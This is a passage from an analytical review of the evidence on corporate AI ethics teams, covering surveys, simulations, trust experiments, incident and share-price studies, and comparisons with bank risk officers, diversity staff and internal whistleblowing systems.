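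Hirsch and colleagues looked for links between particular activities and particular benefits. For instance, companies that had identified how their AI might harm customers reported a larger improvement in product quality. With 14 activities and six kinds of value, there were 84 possible links, and about eight would pass the researchers' 10% threshold for statistical significance by chance. They guarded against this by also requiring large differences, but acknowledged that they had too few respondents for firm conclusions. They also warned that companies with advanced programmes may have been more likely to reply, which would make the results too optimistic.

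### Who does the work and whom they report to

In the Ohio State survey, 60% of companies had made a specific person responsible for this work. Among those companies, 44% named a privacy manager and 28% named an AI ethics or responsible AI officer, so only about one in six of all the companies surveyed had an AI officer in that role. The figure for privacy managers is high partly because the survey went to privacy professionals. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said their company made ethical judgements about AI case by case rather than systematically.

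The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* has a much larger sample of 671 people in 45 countries, surveyed in spring 2024. The IAPP produced it with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Very few organisations had a separate department for AI governance. The privacy department had the main responsibility at 22% of organisations, legal and compliance also at 22%, IT at 17%, and ethics and compliance at only 6%.

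The most senior person working on AI governance reported to the head of the legal department at 23% of organisations, to the chief executive at 17% and to the chief information officer at 14%. The interviews at technology companies suggest that reporting to the head of legal could give ethics staff a powerful ally but narrow their work to legal risks.

Most teams were small. About 78% of respondents expected their organisation to need between one and ten people for AI governance over the next year, and the average was 9.8. Only ten of the 671 respondents said they would need no additional staff, but just 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional. Some of the others presumably planned to give the work to existing employees. 64% of respondents said their budget was insufficient.

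Seven companies also described their own arrangements. Mastercard sends projects that might be high-risk to a council of senior leaders. IBM combines a core team with compliance specialists in its business units, similar to the mixed arrangement that interview studies favour. The companies explained how their reviews work but not how often a review stops or changes a project.

More recent figures on team size are scarce. IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) draws on a later survey of more than 600 people but leaves team sizes to separate publications. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT security and audit workers, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, though different people may have answered each year. If privacy teams are shrinking, many companies will have fewer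 people for AI governance too.

The IAPP and Credo AI also asked whether respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The figure was 74% where ethics and compliance staff were in charge, 67% where the privacy department was, and 36% where IT was. The report concludes that ethics or privacy departments are probably the better choice to lead. But the law had not yet come into force, so respondents were predicting their own success. Organisations with ethics and compliance staff in charge were also larger, with an average of 43,460 employees compared with 24,565 for the whole sample, and larger organisations tended to be more confident whoever led the work.

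### How company size can create a correlation

Company size alone can make AI monitoring look profitable. Suppose there are 500 large companies and 500 small ones, and monitoring has no effect. AI improves revenue growth at 70% of the large companies and 40% of the small ones. Large companies can afford monitoring more easily, so 80% of them have it, compared with 20% of the small ones.

| | Companies | Better revenue growth | Share |
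|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with monitoring | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Large, without | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Small, with monitoring | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Small, without | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| **All with monitoring** | **500** | **320** | **64%** |
| **All without** | **500** | **230** | **46%** |

A survey of these companies would find that those with monitoring were 39% more likely to report better revenue growth, slightly more than EY's 34%. The gap disappears when companies are compared only with others of similar size. EY's announcement contains no such comparison. EY's sample excludes small firms, but a company with $1 billion in revenue still has far less to spend on oversight than one with $100 billion.

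Like a large company, one whose AI products are selling well can have money left over for ethics committees and specialists. Executives also rate their own companies, and one who is pleased with the business will probably rate both its oversight and its results highly. These biases can make oversight look more effective than it is, but if companies set up ethics teams after a scandal, the teams can look less effective than they are.

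EY sells advice on responsible AI, so it benefits if clients believe that oversight helps companies. Its figures may still be accurate, but it has little reason to publicise a survey that found no benefit. The Ohio State researchers had no such advice to sell, but their survey had a very low response rate.

### PwC's simulated companies

Another consulting firm, PwC, has published more precise figures, but they come from a simulation of invented companies. PwC used a computer model with 22 variables to simulate five years for two groups of companies. One group spent an extra 10% of its AI budget on a strong responsible AI programme, and the other did only what the law required. *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025) reports that the first group reached valuations up to 4% higher and revenues up to 3.5% higher than the second.

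Several of the important assumptions in PwC's simulation were guesses. To estimate how often companies have AI incidents, PwC divided the 233 incidents reported to a public database in 2024 by the roughly one million organisations using AI, which gives about 0.02%. It then assumed that the database contains only one in ten publicised incidents, and that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones. Together these assumptions raise the rate to 2% a year. If PwC had used three instead of ten in both assumptions, the rate would be about 0.2%.

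The effectiveness of responsible AI was another of the 22 variables. The finding that a strong programme can halve the number of incidents therefore depends on how effective PwC assumed such programmes to be, not on a count of incidents at real companies.

Preventing incidents can't account for the whole 4% either. Halving a 2% yearly risk would prevent an incident at about one company in 20 over five years. Even if each incident permanently destroyed half of a company's value, this would raise the average valuation by only about 2.5%. The effect in PwC's simulation would be smaller, because companies recovered 90% of their value after an incident, in seven weeks if they had a strong programme and in 25 weeks if they didn't. Much of the 4% must therefore come from what PwC calls a "trust halo", an increase in value that occurs in the simulation even without an incident.

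Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues acknowledge most of this and describe their results as "directional rather than exact". The model could help a company see which assumptions matter most to its own decision. But the 4% is not evidence that investors pay more for companies with ethics staff, which only real share prices could show.

### What makes outsiders trust an AI company

Experiments avoid some of the problems with surveys because researchers randomly assign the descriptions each person sees. For *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (2025), Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups in February 2024. Each participant rated short descriptions (vignettes) of 40 imaginary AI companies. The descriptions covered five features, each with three possible levels, which makes 243 combinations. The researchers discarded each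 participant's first 13 ratings as practice, leaving 16,200 ratings.

The table shows roughly how many points each feature added to a company's rating, compared with the lowest level of the same feature. A company at the lowest level on every feature scored about 2.9.

| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanation of how its AI works | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
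| Benevolence | No view of the benefits to society, ignores customer feedback | Has such a view: +0.69 | Also uses customer feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | Internal | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | Small public dataset | Large public dataset: +0.43 | Small dataset made for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard situations | And in some complex ones: +0.12 | And in many complex ones: +0.14 |

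Transparency and benevolence mattered most. In a second task, participants chose between two companies that each had one outstanding feature, and they picked the transparent company 72% of the time. They cared much less about how well the technology worked, perhaps because they assumed it would work well enough for them.

None of the descriptions mentioned an ethics team. The closest one described a company that followed its own internal standards, which participants trusted less than a company that followed national or international standards. Participants did not rate a company with no standards, so internal standards may still earn more trust than none. The result suggests that outsiders give a company more credit for following rules it did not write. An ethics team might therefore improve its company's reputation more by getting the company to explain its products and listen to users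 than by simply being there.

That is a cautious guess, because participants had no reason to doubt what they read, whereas in real life the claim that a company is open usually comes from the company itself. A real explanation may also reveal a fault, as Twitter's study of its image cropping did, while a one-line description of transparency carries no such risk.

### Claims that turn out to be false

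In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested how people rate a company after learning that it misled them about using AI. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. Participants then read that they had fallen ill and that the insurance covered less than they had expected. Next, they learned whether the company had in fact used AI to calculate their coverage. Each person saw one of the four combinations of claim and actual use, and rated the company from 1 (bad) to 7 (good).

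| | Company said it used AI | Company said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It did use AI | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| It did not use AI | 2.44 | 3.39 |

Falsely claiming to use AI had almost the same effect as truthfully claiming it. But a company that falsely denied using AI scored 1.27 points lower than one that truthfully denied it, a gap of 0.97 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The gap in participants' willingness to renew their policy was 0.78 standard deviations. Participants also felt more betrayed by the false denial, which Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla think explains much of the effect.

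The lie may matter less than these figures suggest, because the two companies also differed in whether they used AI to calculate the disappointing coverage. An insurer that openly used AI scored 0.90 points lower than one that truthfully said it did not. An insurer that used AI but denied it scored only 0.37 points lower than the one that was open about it, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Participants seem to have disliked the use of AI to decide their coverage at least as much as the deception.

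This result is hard to apply to ethics washing because a company that advertises a powerless ethics team resembles both insurers. It claims to do something it doesn't do, like the insurer that falsely boasted of using AI and suffered no penalty, but it also hides something its customers would object to, like the insurer that denied using AI. A direct test would describe the same harmful product to all participants and tell different groups that the company had no ethics team, a team whose warning it ignored, or a team that missed the problem. It could also vary whether the company had advertised the team beforehand.

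Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that critics judge a company by the caution it advertises. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accept that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but they single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and, they argue, has weakened its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's ethics team.

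Anthropic had warned prospective investors in October that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company's share sale went ahead the day after the critics' statement and raised more than $81 billion.

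## Statistical studies of companies, incidents and share prices

EY's figure of $4.4 million for the average loss from AI risks came from executives' estimates. Researchers can avoid relying on estimates by using records that exist for other purposes, such as job advertisements, patents, incident reports and share prices. No published study appears to have used such records to compare companies that have an AI ethics team with similar companies that don't. The closest studies measure something related to a team, such as published principles, or something related to risk, such as the fall in a share price after an AI failure.

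### How many companies have ethics staff

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) provides the largest count, covering 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages and filled in a questionnaire, but only where a document stated the answer explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

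| What the company reports having | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| A strategy or guidelines for AI | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |
| A register of its AI models | 2.7% |

The 31% figure probably overstates how many companies have an ethics team, because a "resource" can be a data protection officer who has taken on AI as an extra duty. The sample also favours companies with a high market value and many employees. On the other hand, a company that employs ethicists but never mentions them in public is counted as having none.

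Board oversight is about ten times as common as an ethics committee. Annual reports routinely describe what the board does but seldom describe junior staff, so the gap may reflect reporting habits rather than decoupling. Thomson Reuters also reports that the share of S&P 500 companies with AI disclosures rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, so repeating the count could show more ethics staff even if companies had hired none.

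Job advertisements give a lower figure. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched AI-related advertisements in 22 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics" and "AI safety". On average, 0.9% contained one in 2025, up from almost none in 2019. Even this figure includes many jobs outside ethics teams. In the United States the phrases were most common in advertisements for legal jobs, at 3.5%, and some of those employers may have just wanted a lawyer who would use AI carefully. Lightcast's *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings* reached a similar conclusion from 184 million American advertisements published between 2019 and 2023.

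Hiring Lab found no link between the strength of a country's AI laws and how often employers there used these phrases. But multinational companies often publish the same job advertisement everywhere, so comparing countries is a poor test of what the law does inside a company. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the interviews, in which ethics staff called the law their best argument.

### Which companies publish AI principles

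Companies that make ethical commitments may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their risk. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital’s Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, studied one likely difference, the need to recruit AI scientists. These scientists are scarce, and many favour responsible AI. Ahmed and Jia therefore expected that the companies competing hardest for these scientists would publish ethical principles.

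Ahmed and Jia listed 8,734 firms that held an AI patent or had advertised at least five AI jobs in 2019. Research assistants searched the web for each firm's principles and found them at 125 firms, or 1.4%. The documents were very similar and shared the themes of privacy, transparency, fairness and bias. Ahmed and Jia measured a firm's demand for scientists by counting its advertisements for AI jobs that required a PhD.

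The statistical tests cover only 496 firms, apparently because the others lacked figures on research spending. Each one-unit increase in demand for AI scientists went with 22% higher odds of having principles. If 5% of firms had principles, that increase would raise the share to about 6%. How much extra hiring one unit represents is unclear. Ahmed and Jia describe the measure as the logarithm of the number of advertisements, but its highest value is 17.1. If this is a natural logarithm, one firm placed more than 25 million advertisements for AI scientists with PhDs, which seems implausible.

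A more persuasive result is that demand for deep-learning scientists predicted whether a firm published principles, while demand for other AI scientists did not. Deep learning is the technique behind most recent AI, and it had the worst shortage of scientists. Ahmed and Jia report that demand for deep-learning scientists still mattered after they allowed for how much research a firm published. They made this adjustment in case firms that do AI research publish principles because they understand the dangers better.

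Publishing principles costs much less than employing a team, so these results may not apply to teams. They give some support to the idea that ethical commitments help with recruitment, which Bevilacqua and colleagues assumed in their return-on-investment framework. Companies behave as if scientists care about principles, although the study does not show that any scientist took a job because of them. The results also give more reason to suspect selection bias in comparisons between firms, since a firm that hires many deep-learning scientists probably builds more ambitious and riskier AI.

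### Talk of responsible AI and patents

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, asked whether companies whose executives talk about responsible AI later invent more. They used a list of 480 keywords to search 2,452 transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, from between 2011 and 2021. They counted a company as paying attention if its executives mentioned the responsible use of AI at least once, then looked at the patents it filed the following year. The data cover 2,670 firm-years (one firm-year is one company in one year).

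In the main estimate, companies that mentioned responsible AI on earnings calls filed roughly 96% more patents than others in the same industry, after adjusting for size, age, profit, research spending and boards. That difference is implausibly large for an effect of the mentions themselves. When Xiong and colleagues reweighted the sample to make the two groups more alike, it fell to about 18%. Most of the first estimate therefore seems to come from other differences between the groups. Some of the remaining 18% may too, because reweighting can only balance characteristics the researchers measured.

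The association also varied between companies. The table converts the published coefficients into approximate percentages.

| Companies | Extra patents where executives mentioned responsible AI |
|---|---|
| Outside high-tech industries | 62% |
| In high-tech industries | 15% |
| Shares change hands often (short-term investors) | 135% |
| Shares change hands less often (long-term investors) | 12% |

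The second row is the most relevant to ethics teams because most well-known teams were at technology companies. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these companies already invent so much that extra attention to responsibility adds little.

Companies whose executives discussed fairness filed about 37% fewer patents, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Xiong and colleagues suggest that audits and reviews may take engineers away from new inventions. If so, defenders of ethics teams should count this as a drawback.

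Xiong and colleagues also conclude that steady attention works better than occasional bursts, but their result appears to contradict this. They measured steadiness by the standard deviation of a company's mentions over several years, which is higher when attention fluctuates more. Companies with a higher standard deviation filed more patents, which favours bursts unless the researchers reversed the scale without saying so.

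The study provides little evidence about the risk of harm. Xiong and colleagues report that attention to responsible AI was associated with lower "innovation risk", which they measure by how much research spending varies as a share of sales. Their data also contain no information on ethics teams, and an executive can praise responsible AI to investors without employing anyone to work on it.

### Who finds the incidents

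Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied harm more directly in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They selected 480 incidents dated 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They left out scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the reports for signs that the company had followed three sets of rules, including the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor high-risk systems after release.

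Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial evidence of compliance with the EU monitoring rule in 87.5% of the incidents that companies found themselves, and in 5.3% of the rest. They suggest that a company that can adopt only one measure should start with internal monitoring.

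The percentages correspond to 21 of 24 incidents and 24 of 456. With only 24 internally detected incidents, the true figure for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. Even 68% is far above 5.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The way the researchers measured compliance is a much bigger problem. They judged whether a company monitored its product partly by how the incident came to light. If a company's engineers notice that a hiring tool rejects too many women, the incident is classed as internally detected, and the same fact counts as evidence of monitoring. Part of the gap would therefore exist even if companies that find their own faults were no better run than others. The gap was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%, under a voluntary American framework that also gives credit for withdrawing a faulty system.

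Selection bias makes the result even harder to interpret. The database contains only incidents that became public, so it omits faults that companies found and fixed privately. If there were 2,000 such faults, companies would have detected 82% of all the problems instead of 5%. The 24 internal cases are also unusual because the company found the fault and the public still heard about it. Some of these companies may have chosen to disclose the fault, which would make them more open than most. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the selection bias, and warn against interpreting the gap as the effect of monitoring.

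The compliance figures do not show how often companies broke the law either. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so the rule did not exist when the earlier incidents happened. A company may also have monitored its product without any journalist mentioning it. The study did not record whether companies had ethics teams, and engineers or customer-service staff may have found many of the 24 faults.

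### What an AI failure does to a share price

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed the value of a company. The researcher can't simply take the fall in the share price on the day, because the whole market may have fallen. *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, a manual, gives the usual solution: the *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) formula for the "abnormal return" is

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

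The researcher estimates α and β from about a year of daily prices before the news. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. On the day of a chatbot scandal, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 3%. The formula predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of $1.8 billion. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days and average them across many events, so that unrelated news about individual companies tends to cancel out.

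The method assumes that the news did not move the market. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that AI news about one company can now affect its whole industry and sometimes the broader market. If the scandal in the example caused half of the market's 1% fall, the formula would wrongly treat 0.6 percentage points of the company's loss as ordinary market movement.

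Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied the method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. On average, the failures reduced the companies' value. Small firms lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than earlier ones. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by safety and privacy failures, and fairness failures did the least.

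This order is awkward for AI ethics teams, because many of them concentrate on bias. But it isn't enough reason for a company to pay for better accuracy testing instead. A discrimination case can take years to reach court, so investors may not know on the first day what it will cost. Share prices also leave out harm to people who never sue.

A large fall in share price may have little to do with harm. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) gives the example of Alphabet, which lost more than $100 billion in market value around the time critics questioned its technical readiness for AI. Investors who think a company is falling behind its rivals want better products sooner, so an ethics team that delayed a launch could have worried them more.

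In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a much larger figure. AI incidents at American financial companies were associated with an average short-term loss of 21.04%, while the rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days. If this were typical, a bank worth $50 billion could justify very large spending on prevention.

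But the study covers only five companies. If four of them had lost 5% and the fifth had lost 85%, the average loss would still be 21%, so unrelated bad news about one company could distort the result. The companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than other firms. The incidents may have caused these problems, but companies already in trouble may also have managed their AI badly, and their shares might have fallen anyway. The study by Song and colleagues is a better guide because it covers 120 failures.

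*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested whether investors expect higher returns from companies that are more exposed to AI risk. It used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to track several types of AI risk, then measured how each company's shares moved with the news. The clearest result was for news related to AI governance and regulation, where the most exposed shares earned about 0.5% a month more than the least exposed, beyond what standard models predict. Not all types of AI risk showed this effect, and when a study tests several types, one may stand out by chance. However, the result fits the interviews, in which managers paid more attention to regulation than to harm.

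### The missing comparison

None of these studies can show whether an ethics team reduces a company's risk. A direct test would follow many companies for several years and record when each one created, closed or strengthened a team. Suppose incidents per 100 launches rose from 10 to 16 at companies that closed a team, and from 8 to 12 at similar companies that kept theirs. The second group's rise of four would represent changes that affected everyone, such as the spread of generative AI. Subtracting it from the first group's rise of six would leave two incidents per 100 launches as the estimated effect of closing a team. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so the test would have to leave out a company like Twitter, where a new owner changed almost everything at once.

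Researchers could already assemble some of the data. Xiong and colleagues used about 535 million employment profiles to measure companies' AI workforces, and researchers could search the same profiles for ethics job titles to see when a team grew or shrank. In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues analysed the ethics and governance skills requested in more than four million AI job advertisements from 2018 to 2023. Researchers could not tell from either source whether a team had the power to delay a launch.

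Incident counts depend heavily on who is counting. The AI Incident Database (2026) had reached incident number 1618 by July 2026, while the OECD's monitor, which collects news reports, listed about 18,500 incidents and hazards that autumn. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' official filings, so researchers can link at least some incidents to listed companies. A company that releases 200 AI products will usually have more incidents than one that releases five, so researchers would also need the number of products each company launched, which companies rarely publish.

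The comparison would need many incidents, especially if the teams' effect is weak. The imaginary company's stronger team prevented 36% of its expected loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 36% cut in incidents, researchers would need about 100 incidents at companies without teams and 65 at otherwise identical companies with them, which is feasible. The weaker team prevented only 10%. Detecting a cut of that size would take about 2,800 incidents in total, more than the whole AI Incident Database contained in July 2026. A study that found no effect could therefore easily have missed a weak one.

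A large company could run a better test on its own by making ethics review compulsory in one division at a time, in random order, and comparing the faults that appear after launch in divisions with and without the requirement. It would know how many products each division launched and what happened to the reviewers' advice. Since the same reviewers could advise every division, the test would also separate the effect of a stronger mandate from that of having a team.

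## Evidence on mandate from bank risk officers, diversity staff and internal reporting systems

No AI company appears to have published a test like that. But companies have for decades paid people to question profitable decisions, in jobs whose results are easier to measure. Banks have risk officers, many large employers have diversity staff, and American public companies must give employees a way to report misconduct. Some studies of these functions separate the effect of having one from the effect of giving it authority.

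### The rank of bank risk officers

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the country's bank assets at the end of 2007. Traders and executives can earn large bonuses from risks that pay off for years and then cause a huge loss. Ellul and Yerramilli expected a strong and independent risk department to limit such losses. The other possibility was that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy regulators but give them no real power.

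They used each bank's public filings from 1994 to 2009 to combine six facts into one index:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or someone equivalent
- whether that person was an executive
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
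- whether the committee met more often than average

Banks had a chief risk officer in 81% of the yearly records, but the officer was an executive in only 40% and among the five highest paid in 21%.

The main measure of risk was how much a bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, typically 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had a figure 5% to 13% lower the following year, which would reduce a 4.7% fall to between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the 2007–2008 crisis. In ordinary years, their shares did no better than other banks', possibly because investors don't value a safeguard until they need it.

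Cautious banks may take fewer risks and also hire stronger risk officers. The banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out caution as the explanation by comparing each bank with itself over time, and by predicting each bank's risk management score from the improvements that other banks of similar size had made after 1998. Stronger risk management was still linked to lower risk, but they acknowledge that it is very hard to separate the effect of risk officers from a bank's changing appetite for risk.

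The study is better evidence on seniority than on staffing or formal powers, because the index does not record how many people worked on risk or whether they could stop a trade. Seniority was also not the whole explanation. During the crisis, the officer's relative pay was linked mainly to higher profits, while an experienced and active board committee was linked to fewer bad loans and smaller share-price losses. When each bank was compared with itself over the longer period, neither the officer's pay nor the committee alone was clearly linked to risk.

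### Risk officers required by law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and later rules required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the requirements, before and after the rules. This kind of before-and-after comparison is missing for AI ethics teams.

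The new committees had no detectable effect on risk, though that result comes from only 14 banks. The new risk officers appeared to raise risk by 23%, but that estimate comes from only four banks, and the increase disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had these arrangements, so it had more room to fall afterwards.

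The conclusion did not change when the researchers used data up to 2018. They ran 120 versions of the analysis, which they summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Risk was significantly higher in 14% of them and significantly lower in 3%, a share that chance alone could easily produce. The rest showed no significant difference.

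Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had a risk function, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong it was, so their results are compatible. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law demands it may not listen to that person. The new rules required the officer to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether officers did so.

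A 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid comes closest in this research to testing the effect of a reporting line. In 2007 and 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board of directors had better share returns, while having a risk committee made no difference. This is some evidence for giving ethics staff direct access to the board. It is little help in judging a move like Google's, which put its responsibility staff under the division that lobbies governments.

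A risk officer can also increase a bank's risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argue that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy more of the new, complex derivatives that worried regulators. According to the American Sociological Association, Pernell thinks risk officers "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits by taking as much risk as was permitted. An ethics team under pressure to prove its commercial value could also start to encourage risk-taking.

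Their other explanation is that appointing a risk officer led other managers to relax. Pernell suggests, in a University of Toronto article, that managers took the new post as a sign that someone else was dealing with risk, so they had less reason to police their own departments. OpenAI would avoid this danger by spreading responsibility for ethics across its teams. A company can also guard against it by keeping product managers answerable for harm after it hires specialists.

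### Diversity staff, committees and training

Research on diversity programmes makes OpenAI's approach look weaker. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They combined each workplace's annual federal reports on its employees' race and sex with a survey of which of seven diversity measures it had adopted and when. They then compared the make-up of each workplace's management with and without each measure, adjusting for lawsuits, recruitment drives and changes in the labour market.

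The table shows the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
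| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

Committees and full-time staff were the only measures that helped all three groups. But by 2002, 39% of the workplaces had training, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff. Employers may have preferred training because it doesn't interfere with promotion decisions.

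The gains look smaller in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%, and white women from 23% to about 26%. Most of these managers were probably junior, so the study can't show whether anyone reached top management.

Kalev and colleagues explain the pattern with the theory of decoupling. When diversity is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility", managers with production and financial targets neglect it. Training also worked better for white women where the employer had made someone responsible through a committee, specialist staff or an affirmative action plan. For black women and black men, combining training with these measures made no clear difference.

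The study is good evidence for making someone responsible, but it did not measure whether diversity staff could overrule a manager. Federal rules required government contractors to give the head of their affirmative action plan authority, resources and access to top management. Many contractors failed to write or update a plan at all, so the rules are weak evidence of how much power these people had. Employers also chose when to act. A new chief executive who cared about diversity might have set up a committee and would have promoted more women even without it, and comparing a workplace with itself over time can't rule that out.

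An earlier study by Edelman and Petterson found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but they expanded recruitment programmes, which did. An ethics team might likewise appear to have no effect if researchers credited its results to the tests and checks it introduced.

### Complaints, lawsuits and fines

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports of possible misconduct at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer significant lawsuits and smaller government fines. This suggests that more reports mean managers hear about wrongdoing in time to deal with it, rather than that the company has more wrongdoing.

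The researchers measured the size of these links in an earlier version of the work, which covered more than 900 companies and is summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Companies whose use of the reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. Heavier use of reporting systems was not associated with more complaints to regulators, so there is no sign that letting employees object internally encourages them to complain externally.

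A company with more complaints can be safer if its managers fix enough of the problems reported. Suppose one company has 100 problems and employees report 80 of them, while another has 80 problems and employees report 20. If managers at both companies fix half of the reported problems, the first is left with 60 problems and the second with 70. If they fix only a tenth, the first is left with 92 and the second with 78. The first company ends up with fewer problems only if managers fix more than a third of those reported.

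The result is also evidence against treating a lack of internal reports as a success. In an article republished by NAVEX Global (2018), Stubben and Welch write that many leadership teams aimed to receive no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees about the reporting system. An executive who judges an ethics team by how few disputes it causes could make the same mistake.

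Good management is an obvious alternative explanation, since well-run companies might attract fewer lawsuits with or without a hotline. Companies that used their systems heavily were also older and more profitable, and among larger firms, those with weak corporate governance used them less. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells reporting systems and so benefits from a favourable result.

The study is only indirect evidence about disputes over AI products. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. An anonymous report about a bullying manager is quite different from a public dispute like the one over Timnit Gebru's paper. The finding supports giving ethics staff a safe way to raise objections with senior management, but it does not show that fights with product teams over authority are good for a company.

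### How far the comparison holds

These functions are worth learning from because the people in them have much the same problem as AI ethics staff. They warn managers whose pay depends on sales or growth about losses that may never happen. Many AI ethics practitioners also report having a title and a process but little influence over decisions. Managers probably have similar reasons for ignoring warnings about mortgages and warnings about chatbots.

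Outside pressure is a serious difference between these functions and AI ethics teams. Regulators examine banks, a federal agency collects employers' figures on race and sex, and the law requires public companies to have a reporting system. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, found that risk and profits both rose at large American banks after a 2018 law loosened their supervision, though most of these banks presumably still had risk officers. An ethics team with no regulator behind it may therefore achieve less than a bank's risk department of the same rank. The Dodd-Frank results also suggest that a law requiring companies to appoint an AI ethics officer would do little by itself.

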